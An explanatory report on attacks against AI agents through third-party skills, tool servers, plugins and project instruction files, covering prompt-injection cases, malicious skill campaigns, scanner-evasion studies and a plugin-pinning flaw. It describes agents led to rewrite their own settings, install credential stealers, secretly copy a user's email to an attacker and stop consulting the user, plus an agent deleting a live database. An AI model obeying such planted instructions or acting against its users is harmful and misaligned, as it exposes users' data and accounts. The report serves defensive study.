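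Li and colleagues tried to exploit 40 flagged cases in an isolated environment. They succeeded with 21 of the 22 flaws in skills' own code and none of the 14 in dependencies. They therefore advise registries to prioritize flaws in a skill's own code over dependency alerts. This is a sound way to use reviewers' time, because the team confirmed about one in three own-code alerts but only one in 33 dependency alerts, and an own-code flaw of this kind lets the attacker run commands. The 40 cases weren't a random sample, so 21 of 22 isn't a general success rate.

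In a further experiment, the researchers gave 200 of the flagged skills to a live agent along with poisoned content, and the attacker's command ran in 97 cases. In 95 of these, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line, which carried out the embedded command before the skill started. Human reviewers had found no exploitable flaw in 56 of the 97 skills. When the researchers replaced the command line with a tool that passes inputs on as plain text, only 10 of the 97 attacks still worked. So the agent's harness was at fault in most cases, and most of these attacks would still have worked if a registry had repaired every flawed skill.

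The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model now far behind those in commercial agents. In a smaller trial, the larger GPT-4o refused inputs that were plainly code but passed on ordinary-looking values. The attack success rate could therefore be quite different today, but the difference between the two ways of passing inputs depends much less on the model.

Honest skill authors also include risky commands in their instructions. Li and colleagues estimate that 266 skills have a risky installation command in the setup section of SKILL.md, such as one that downloads a script and immediately runs it, while about 40 have one in a separate installer. The harness doesn't run installers automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill and may run the commands in it. Checking only installers would miss most of these commands.

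Tool servers have flaws too. Check Point, a security company, found problems in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to treat such a figure with caution, since a scan may report flaws that no agent's input can reach.

### Project files and the trust prompt

Coding agents read settings and instruction files from the project folder they work in. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder before working in it. Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, an attacker adds a settings file containing a hook to a shared software project. A developer downloads the project to review a proposed change and starts Claude Code, which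 reads the settings and runs the hook before asking about trust.

The model plays no part in this attack, so a better model wouldn't prevent it. The harness read or ran a project's settings before the user had answered, and Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer first. Check Point reported related problems, including a project file that could start a malicious tool server without warning, and ETN reports that these have also been fixed.

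Plain instruction files are harder to deal with because agents are supposed to follow them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. In October 2026, Forever Security, which monitors agents on its customers' computers, reported that it had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a malicious software package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, 2026).

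The Downloads folder matters because a website can save a file there without a click. In Forever's demonstration, the file arrived as the visitor left the web page, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Operating systems ask for confirmation before running a downloaded program, but they show no warning for a text file. Codex ignores AGENTS.md files in untrusted folders, but one earlier session in Downloads is enough to make that folder trusted.

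Forever then tested the customer's file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the real package. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package, whatever task the user gave it. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session also ran the attacker's command. Codex refused a short request to install the same package, but the file was long and written like dull engineering guidelines.

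Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which presented a settings change as a switch to the company's internal gateway. The change actually sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, through a server the researchers controlled. Claude made the change in about half of the tests, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account.

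Forever's customer data suggest that many people are exposed. About half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from that folder. BleepingComputer, a security news site, confirmed that a web page could deliver a harmless test file in this way, but nobody knows how the real file reached the customer's computer.

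Harnesses could do more to prevent this kind of attack, although the researchers say OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. The attack on Codex relied on the agent being able to rewrite its own settings for the whole computer. A harness could require a person's approval for that change, whatever the instruction file contained. The attack also relied on trust in a folder extending to files added later, which is the same weakness that a rug pull exploits.

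Vendors and researchers disagree about how much a trust prompt should count. Forever also found ways for a malicious project to read files anywhere on the computer through the browsers built into several coding tools. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user would already have agreed to trust the project. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that a coding agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic's figures give him some support, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. An attack can also use a file that triggers no trust prompt, such as an ordinary README. The AI Now Institute used one to get Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program in modes where they approve their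 own commands, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026).

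## How common are these attacks, and what harm have they done?

Many of the attacks above were researchers' demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often people suffer one. Judging how common attacks are requires distinguishing vulnerable skills, malicious skills and actual harm. Vulnerable skills have a weakness, such as a careless script, that an attacker might or might not exploit. Far fewer skills are malicious, meaning that someone wrote them to do harm. The actual harm includes people losing data, money or control of an account.

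Headlines often merge the three. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to software developers, announced its audit of skills with "prompt injection in 36%" and 1,467 malicious payloads. It also told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. None of these figures counts people who were harmed.

### Skills with a weakness

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They dropped duplicates, very short files, skills not in English and skills that had already disappeared from their source, which left 31,132. Each of these went through up to three stages:

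1. A rule-based scanner searched the scripts and SKILL.md for suspicious text, such as code that reads stored passwords or a command that downloads a script and runs it.
2. LLM Guard, an open-source set of text classifiers, looked for hidden text, exposed secrets and attempts to manipulate the agent. A hit at either of these two stages made the skill a candidate, and 12,847 skills became candidates.
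3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, read each candidate in full. A skill counted as vulnerable if the model confirmed a problem with a confidence of at least 0.6. To overrule the rule-based scanner, the model needed 0.8.

In total, 8,126 skills (26.1%) had at least one weakness. The most common were ways for data to leak out (13.3% of all skills) and excessive access to the user's machine (11.8%). Only 0.7% contained prompt injection, so Snyk's 36% must come from a much looser definition or a very different set of skills.

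To check their method, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its verdicts. They found a weakness in 63. The automated method flagged 60 skills and was right about 52 of them, which gives a precision (the share of flagged skills that deserved it) of 52/60, or 86.7%. Its recall (the share of weak skills it found) was 52/63, or 82.5%. The researchers then corrected the headline figure for both kinds of error:

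p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) ≈ 0.265

Here q is the share of skills the method flagged, Se is its recall and Sp is the share of sound skills it did not flag. The estimate barely changes because missed skills and false alarms nearly cancel out. The researchers put the true share between 23% and 30%. Their margin of 4.7 points on the precision looks too narrow, because a standard 95% interval for only 60 flagged skills runs from about 76% to 93%.

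The more important limit is that the 86.7% measures agreement with people who were looking for dangerous patterns, which may be neither exploitable nor deliberate. Almost half of the flagged skills had only minor faults, such as not specifying exact versions of the code libraries they use. Skills for testing a company's defences have to read credentials, and the method flagged 67.4% of these skills. The researchers reviewed 60 of those by hand and judged about two thirds to be legitimate tools.

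They also put 5.2% of all skills in a high-severity group, whose patterns they say strongly suggest malicious intent. But they assigned severity to each pattern in advance, without judging the individual skill. A manual review of the 87 skills they considered most dangerous found clear signs of malice in only 23, so the 5.2% is not a malware rate. Li and colleagues counted only code flaws that an attacker's text could reach, and confirmed such flaws in about 0.6% of ClawHub's skills.

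### Skills written to do harm

Yi Liu, who led that study, also led *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which looked for malicious intent by running suspicious skills and watching what they did. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 and picked out 4,287 as suspicious, using text patterns together with a model that read the instructions. They ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated Linux environment stocked with fake passwords and keys. In 762 cases the skill did something alarming, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two researchers separately reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. The registries later removed all 157.

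The true number is higher, though it is hard to say by how much. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. Applied to all the unconfirmed candidates, that rate would add about 80 skills and raise the share to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code or instructions that lay dormant during the 60-second test. That doesn't prove these skills are malicious, but if all of them were, the share would be about 4%. The researchers never ran the 94,000 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

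Researchers describe two types of attacker. "Data Thieves", with 110 skills, download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. "Agent Hijackers", with 16, use written instructions rather than code to turn the agent against its user. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of every message without asking or telling the user. Another skill forbade the agent to use the tool it has for asking the user questions. Eight skills did both, and 23 did neither.

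Liu and colleagues conclude that the two methods are separate strategies because so few skills combine them. They support this with an odds ratio, which is 1 when two features are unrelated. The counts above give (8 × 23) / (110 × 16), or about 0.1. But a skill enters this collection only if it does at least one malicious thing, so any two methods that are each enough to qualify will look like alternatives, even if attackers choose them independently. A single publisher also accounts for 85 of the 157 skills, which each imitate a different brand and share 26 identical lines. Without that publisher, between 25 and 35 Data Thieves remain, so the two types are much closer in number than they first appear. The types are still useful to defenders, because software that watches for downloaded code won't catch a skill that relies only on written instructions.

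### ClawHavoc

In early 2026, researchers at Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and judged 341 to be malicious. They traced 335 of those to what appeared to be one campaign, which they named ClawHavoc. Koi sells companies control over the software their employees install.

The attackers published skills under names people were likely to search for, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 misspellings or variants of "clawhub". The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed another program to install first. Windows users were told to download a zip file whose password kept antivirus software from scanning its contents, and Mac users were told to copy a script from a web page and paste it into the command line. The script downloaded a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram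 for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The attackers used the registry to spread ordinary malware through fake installation steps that either a person or an agent could follow, so the campaign needed no weakness in the model. Of the other six skills, two were search tools for a betting market that worked as advertised but hid a command that gave the attacker control of the machine, and one was a weather tool that sent the agent's settings file to an outside address. The remaining three fetched their Mac malware from the same server address as the main campaign, so ClawHavoc may be slightly larger than Koi's count.

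By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi has a commercial interest in the problem, but other security researchers were finding malicious ClawHub skills at the same time. OpenSourceMalware updated *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) twice in early February as the number of malicious skills rose.

There is little evidence of how many victims there have been. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installs of one copycat skill that remained active after ClawHub removed the original. ClawHub then began to screen what people published. Between February and May, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the screening hadn't blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved.

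### The cloned skills on skills.sh

The second large campaign ran through July 2026 on Vercel's registry, skills.sh. Zenity Labs found the campaign and describes it in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Zenity, which sells security for agents, calls the attacker Karli, after the GitHub account.

- **July 2:** Karli registered a web address one letter away from the name of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole Paperclip project into a look-alike GitHub organisation.
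- **July 5:** The copied skills recorded their first installs on skills.sh. They were still harmless.
- **July 11:** Karli added a setup document to seven places in the project. It told agents to download a program, run it and delete it. On the same day the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list.
- **July 13 and 20:** Karli also published two infected packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one.
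- **July 30:** Karli added a script that started the malware automatically when someone installed the copied Paperclip.
- **August 2:** Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and the projects behind them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

Defenders on PyPI noticed the attacker within hours, but the same attacker's skills stayed up for three weeks. The skills were also harder to inspect. Their main files described real tasks, and the harmful command was in a second document that an agent would open only if it had to install Paperclip. Loading files only as needed saves space in the model's context, but it also kept the command out of sight. On a Mac or Unix machine, the program checked 127 places for login keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, then sent whatever it found to Karli's server.

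The skills' displayed install counts added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity warns that this isn't a number of people and says it doesn't know how many victims there were. The total differs from a count of victims for several reasons:

- The registry counts installs, so a person who installs a skill on three machines, or an automated system that reinstalls it every day, counts each time.
- Zenity added up the counters of several skills that came from the same project and referred to one another. Some individual counters stood near 300,000, and six of those make about 1.7 million. If most installers took the whole set, the total counts each of them about six times.
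- Some of the installs date from before July 11, when the skills were clean.
- Installing a skill doesn't run the harmful command. For most of the campaign, an agent first had to open the setup document and follow it.
- People can inflate the counters. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports on a malicious skill that someone had artificially promoted within a registry. Zenity doesn't say that Karli did this, but a place on the trending list would have been a reason to.

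The total also leaves out any copies of the instructions that people made in other projects, since the counter on skills.sh doesn't register them. Companies' network logs would be better evidence, because an upload to Karli's server means that the program ran on the machine that sent it. Zenity asks defenders to search for these uploads.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats the caveat, while TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* mentions the 1.7 million downloads and the victims in the same headline.

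### Why the malicious share varies so much

Koi first counted about one in eight ClawHub skills as malicious, while Liu and colleagues counted about one in 600 across two other registries. Most of the difference comes from one source publishing skills in bulk.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Share without the largest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | 0.07% |
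| ClawHub, first count (Koi) | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | 0.24% |
| ClawHub, February 16, 2026 (Koi) | more than 10,700 | 824 | under 7.7% | not known |

Excluding ClawHavoc's skills, six of the remaining 2,522 were malicious, a share of the same order as in the larger registries. Publishing a skill takes almost no effort, and many of ClawHavoc's skill names were the same phrase with a random ending. In a registry of fewer than 3,000 skills, one determined group could publish more than a tenth of the catalogue.

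The methods also differed. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved within a minute on Linux. ClawHavoc's programs were for Windows and Mac, so the test might have missed some of the skills that Koi caught. The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied mostly list skills found in public GitHub projects. An attacker offering fake tools would gain more from ClawHub, where OpenClaw's users go to choose skills.

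Neither share measures a user's risk, because people don't install skills at random. The copied Paperclip skills made up around 0.01% of a registry that had passed 69,000 skills by February, but they still spent the month on the trending list. A user's risk depends more on whether a bad skill ranks highly than on how many bad skills the registry holds.

### Recorded harm

Records of harm mix real losses with demonstrations. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a demonstration by researchers at Cato CTRL that an innocent-looking skill for making GIFs could deliver ransomware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* lists the same work among "real-world incidents" that it says confirm exploitation at scale. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database built to keep the two separate. It classifies the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live database in July 2025 as real harm, but the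 email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which researchers demonstrated a month earlier, only as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented any harm to customers.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public site for that database, warns against treating its totals as attack rates: "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

A second catalogue suggests that attackers cause a small part of the harm on record. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents, of which 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product already on sale. Only 72 incidents caused harm in the wild. Of those, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injection. The recent growth is also mostly in accidents. Incidents without an adversary rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in January to October 2026, while attacks rose from 50 to 59.

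These numbers probably understate theft, because a public catalogue can include only what someone discovered and reported. An owner notices a missing database right away, but may not learn for months that someone copied a login key, and may never connect the theft to a skill.

Public reports of agent incidents are often incomplete. Manifold Security, which sells protection for agents, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The ledger held 59 incidents on October 30, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. Only about 14 of the incidents (24%) came with a full account of the root cause, and about 7 (12%) with the exact model and version.

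The 59 cases therefore can't be reliably sorted by whether they involved a third-party skill or tool. The published summary mentions cases ranging from escapes from isolated environments to supply-chain compromises, but gives no count of each. Even with a count, about 45 cases would lack a complete explanation, enough to turn a small minority into a majority or the reverse.

More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, have proposed a common reporting scheme for such cases. Participants would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong (Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026)). If those records identified the installed components, an analyst could use them to sort the cases, which isn't possible with Manifold's sources.

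### Attacks on agents and attacks on organisations

The claim that third-party skills and tools are now the main attack surface can refer to agents or to whole organisations. For agents, the evidence is mixed. ClawHavoc and the skills.sh campaign are real, large-scale attacks, and both came through registries. But most of the recorded harm involving agents had no attacker, and no catalogue here is detailed enough to rank skills against poisoned emails and web pages or stolen logins.

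Some cases in this literature aren't attacks on agents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code with malicious tool servers to map networks and collect credentials. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes the same campaign as using a harmless-looking skill to install a backdoor. If the first account is right, the hackers were the agent's users and their targets were other organisations. The campaign would then show what an agent can do for an intruder, but not that outsiders' tools had turned an agent against its owner.

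Counts of malicious skills can't be compared with the entry points that investigators at Verizon and Mandiant trace in their yearly breach reports, which would be the benchmark for organisations.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Verizon's finding that supply-chain incidents made up only 2% of claims but had a median cost of over $252,000, against $83,000 for breaches in general. A malicious skill is one kind of supply-chain attack, so the figures are consistent with a danger that is rare but expensive. However, they cover every kind of supplier and sort claims by type of incident, so they don't show how often attackers got in through an agent.

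Breach reports could also miss attacks that came through skills. Karli's program collected cloud credentials and login keys, which an intruder can use weeks later from another machine. An investigator who finds a valid login in the company's records may classify the case as stolen credentials, and the skill that leaked them may no longer be on the developer's laptop.

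## Can checks before installation stop them?

Because a theft is hard to trace back to a skill, registries and companies have good reason to inspect skills before anyone installs them. The usual tool is a skill scanner, which examines a skill and returns a verdict, such as allow or block.

### How a skill scanner works

The simplest scanners search for patterns. One open-source scanner flags any line that contains both `curl`, a common download command, and a web address. Such rules are fast and easy to explain, but they also flag many legitimate setup scripts.

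Other scanners analyse the structure of the code. One from Qualixar works out what a skill's code can do and flags anything beyond the permissions the skill declares. Some also trace data flow, as Li and colleagues did on ClawHub.

A scanner can also use a language model as a judge. It puts the readable files into a prompt, sometimes with a checklist of threats, and asks the model whether the files are harmful. The model can recognise a harmful step written in ordinary prose, but the skill's author can write text that misleads the model, just as the same text might mislead the agent.

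The slowest method is to run the skill in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and watch which files it opens and where it sends data.

Cisco's open-source scanner uses text patterns, data-flow tracing and signatures in YARA, a format that malware analysts use to describe known malicious files. It can then pass the results to a language model. NVIDIA also publishes an open-source scanner. According to The Hacker News (2026), both check the package they receive, meaning SKILL.md and the files that come with it.

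### Scores on known malicious skills

*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% of the malicious ones and raised 82 false alarms. VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products, caught 21.6% and raised only four. Both look for explicit signs of an attack, but a harmful step in a skill often reads like a normal prerequisite. Scanners that use a language model caught more but also flagged harmless skills that install helper programs or ask for access tokens.

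A stricter check can fail so many skills that its results stop being useful. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares what a skill's documentation promises with what its code can do, and also looks for dangerous combinations of skills. In an audit of 2,500 skills from ClawHub, more than 90% of the most popular ones failed. Far fewer skills than that are malicious, so a registry couldn't use such a result to decide which ones to remove.

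The skills in these tests had not necessarily been written to fool a scanner. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested skills disguised to evade scanners. The researchers made disguised copies of 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub, keeping the harmful behaviour, and ran them through eight scanners. With the better of two disguises, each scanner passed more than 90% of the copies whose originals it had flagged. In a separate test, disguising skills caused no measurable drop in how well Codex and Claude Code completed tasks with them.

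The result is less certain for Cisco's scanner than for most of the others. Because scans with a language model are expensive, the researchers ran that scanner on a random sample of only 100 skills. It raised 26 findings before the disguise, so its score depends on 26 skills at most. The scanners are open source and the researchers had read their rules, so the result describes a careful attacker rather than an average one.

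Scanners can do well against careless attackers. In another test by Ji and colleagues, Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of 622 real malicious skills in their original form, but only about 10% of the disguised copies. The researchers recommend keeping such scanners as a lightweight first filter, but not relying on them to decide what is safe to install.

### Running the skill to see what it does

The same team built SkillDetonate, which checks a skill's behaviour by having an agent use it in a sandbox, as a victim's agent would. When the skill opens a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate supplies a meaningless marker instead of the contents. It follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text. It raises an alarm if the marker is sent to an address outside an approved list, or if the skill writes to folders it shouldn't touch or installs a program from an untrusted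 source.

The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, SkillDetonate flagged 16% of harmless skills instead of 2%, because harmless skills may also read a settings file and use the network.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark and 87% of real malicious skills, and the disguises made little difference. Both the 87% and the 2% could be worse in a real registry. The 87% is based on 622 of the 703 real skills in *MalSkillBench*. Ji and colleagues left out the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce those skills' effects in a single Linux sandbox. If the tool had missed all 81, its rate would be about 77%. A registry can't leave such skills out, and ClawHavoc's malware ran on Windows and Mac.

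The 2% comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless samples, made up of 50 skills in three versions each. Even if the samples were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to nearly 6%. The harmless skills also came from the benchmark rather than a registry, where harmless ones do a wider range of unusual things.

In most of the misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no harmful behavior to observe. Some skills needed a live server or an account that the sandbox didn't provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

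A test takes about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes the extra time as worthwhile for a check that runs once at installation. A registry would need nearly 18 days to test 10,000 skills on one machine, or a few hours on a hundred, and would need to test each skill again whenever its author updated it.

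### When most skills are honest

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. If m is the malicious share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d·m / (d·m + f·(1 − m))

The table applies SkillDetonate's 87% and 2% rates to 10,000 skills. The 0.16% is the share of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious in two large registries, and 12% is close to Koi's first count on ClawHub. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, which gives the 1.9% if each malicious skill contains one payload.

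| Malicious share | Malicious skills | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 16 | 14 | 2 | 200 | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 13 | 198 | 31% |
| 1.9% | 191 | 166 | 25 | 196 | 46% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 1,044 | 156 | 176 | 86% |

A registry where 1% of skills are malicious would get 285 alarms, 198 of them for skills by honest authors. Blocking every flagged skill automatically would drive those authors away, so the registry needs people to review the alarms. It could also run a second test on the flagged skills. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 80 skills would still be flagged, and 76 of them would be malicious, down from 87 after the first test. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because different tools tend to flag the same harmless skills.

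Scanners' alarms are more reliable on benchmarks than they would be in a registry with few malicious skills, because about half the skills in the benchmarks are malicious. On *MalSkillBench*, 93% of the alarms from Snyk's scanner were real. With the same error rates, only about 12% would be real in a registry where 1% of skills are malicious. About 69% of VirusTotal's alarms would be real in that registry, but it would find only 22% of the malicious skills. A registry might reasonably use a tool like VirusTotal to remove skills without human review, and have its staff check the alarms from a more sensitive one.

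A company needs far fewer skills than a registry holds, so it can tolerate false alarms, since an employee can often find a substitute for an honest skill the scanner rejects. Malicious skills that pass the scan are the bigger concern. If 1% of skills are malicious, about one in 750 of those SkillDetonate clears is malicious (13 of 9,715). A company that installed 200 cleared skills at random would have roughly a 24% chance of installing at least one malicious skill, compared with 87% if it had checked nothing. The scanner greatly reduces the risk, but the company still has to plan for a malicious skill on one of its machines.

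All these figures are for attackers who publish a skill once and don't try again if it is rejected. An attacker who publishes 20 different skills, each with a 13% chance of passing, has about a 94% chance of getting at least one through. But mass publication also helps defenders. Campaigns such as ClawHavoc reuse the same text and servers, so one caught skill can lead a reviewer to the others.

### AIR's landing-page skill

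In June 2026 the security company AIR reported a test in which it fooled reviewers, scanners and users with one skill. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a skill collection on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, which are similar to likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so anyone who looked up the skill saw the collection's star count. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

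The skill told the agent to follow the documentation on an outside website that AIR controlled, and contained no setup instructions itself. At first the address led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones that skills.sh uses. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script.

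The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR described it as harmless, though it collected addresses from people who hadn't agreed to take part.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. The Hacker News cautions that nobody has independently confirmed these claims and that AIR used the same article to promote its skill marketplace. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the 26,000 as AIR's figure, so it isn't a second confirmation. AIR counted agents by the addresses it received, and the total could be too high if it didn't remove duplicates.

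The security consultancy Trail of Bits had shown the same weakness three weeks before AIR, when it got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, because the scanner always checks a fixed package. Anthropic's documentation also warns that a skill that fetches outside pages is risky, since the pages can change after the review.

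SkillDetonate would probably have passed AIR's skill too, because the agent would have opened the website during the test and found Google's real instructions. A scanner could flag every skill that sends agents to an outside page for instructions, but many legitimate skills do this. A company can remove the problem for the skills it uses by copying the documentation into the skill and deleting the link, but someone then has to keep the copy up to date.

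### Pinning, signing and provenance

Reviewers can also try to make sure that the skill people install is the one that was reviewed. One way is pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version. The most reliable way to pin a skill is with a hash, a short code calculated from the files' contents. If anyone changes a file, the hash no longer matches.

A digital signature adds proof of who made the files. Provenance is the record of where a component came from, such as which project it was built from and who built it. *Agent Skill Security* lists existing tools for signing and tracking components. Sigstore signs software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets standards for provenance, and a software bill of materials lists the components a program contains.

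*Agent Skill Security* also notes that none of them assesses what a skill's text will lead a model to do. In AIR's test, the company could have signed its skill with its real name, and the signature would have passed every check. A provenance record would have been more useful against Karli, who copied the Paperclip project, because it would have shown that the skills came from a look-alike organisation. But someone would have had to compare that record with the real project's name.

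A component pinned to an exact version can still bring in unpinned dependencies. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a tool server that James Lagermann of Corelight, which sells network monitoring, studied in the company's lab. The server's settings named one exact release, but it ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. The launcher fixed the server's version but looked up versions of its dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Of 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles encryption.

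Corelight then examined 35 tool servers from two catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup had the same weakness or fetched new packages at each installation. The sample wasn't random, but it included servers from vendors' own catalogues, where companies find them.

Corelight fixed the problem for five servers by installing every package once from a list of exact versions and hashes. Over the next two weeks, users and their agents started those servers 457 times, and the packages never changed. But in one frozen server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that affected security.

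A company therefore has to choose between risking a hijacked update and leaving a known flaw unrepaired. Waiting a few days before accepting ordinary updates would avoid many hijacked packages, since defenders caught Karli's two infected Python packages within hours. It would have helped less with Karli's skills, which stayed online for three weeks. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains every night and updates any with a known flaw the next morning, which would be a lot of work for a company with hundreds of servers.

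### Plugin4Shell

Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, let a marketplace pin a plugin to a hash that identifies one reviewed version. On September 17, 2026, AIR published a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how these agents enforce pins. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's code repository could make an agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed version.

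The flaw could also affect people who had already installed the plugin. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer reviewed version, the agent could fetch the attacker's code without the user doing anything.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on September 27:

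| Product | Company's response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The public change log lists the new check, and AIR verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry in the change log describes one |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on August 4 that it had retired the product |

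GitHub replied that its own platform blocks the trick, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. This protects plugins stored on GitHub, but Copilot can also install plugins from other hosts. AIR says Bitbucket and privately run servers allow the trick. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

Anthropic's release notes did not mention the flaw. By September 18, the vendors had published no security advisories, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that many companies use to track flaws. An IT department that relied on these sources to decide which updates were urgent would have had no reason to install the update quickly.

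An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, which may be easier to get than it sounds. AIR says it found 925 skills in use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, and that these skills had reached 134,000 agents. The figures are AIR's own, and AIR says customers of its marketplace were safe from Plugin4Shell. But Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes, which confirms that the flaw was real.

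The simple remedy is for the agent to calculate which version of a plugin it has fetched and compare that with the pinned version. Only the agent can do this reliably, because it fetches the plugin on the user's machine after the marketplace has finished its review.

### What a check at installation cannot see

Even if every scanner were accurate and every pinned version stayed the same, a check before installation couldn't examine text that doesn't exist yet, such as the next version of a web page, a remote tool server's reply or an email that arrives next month.

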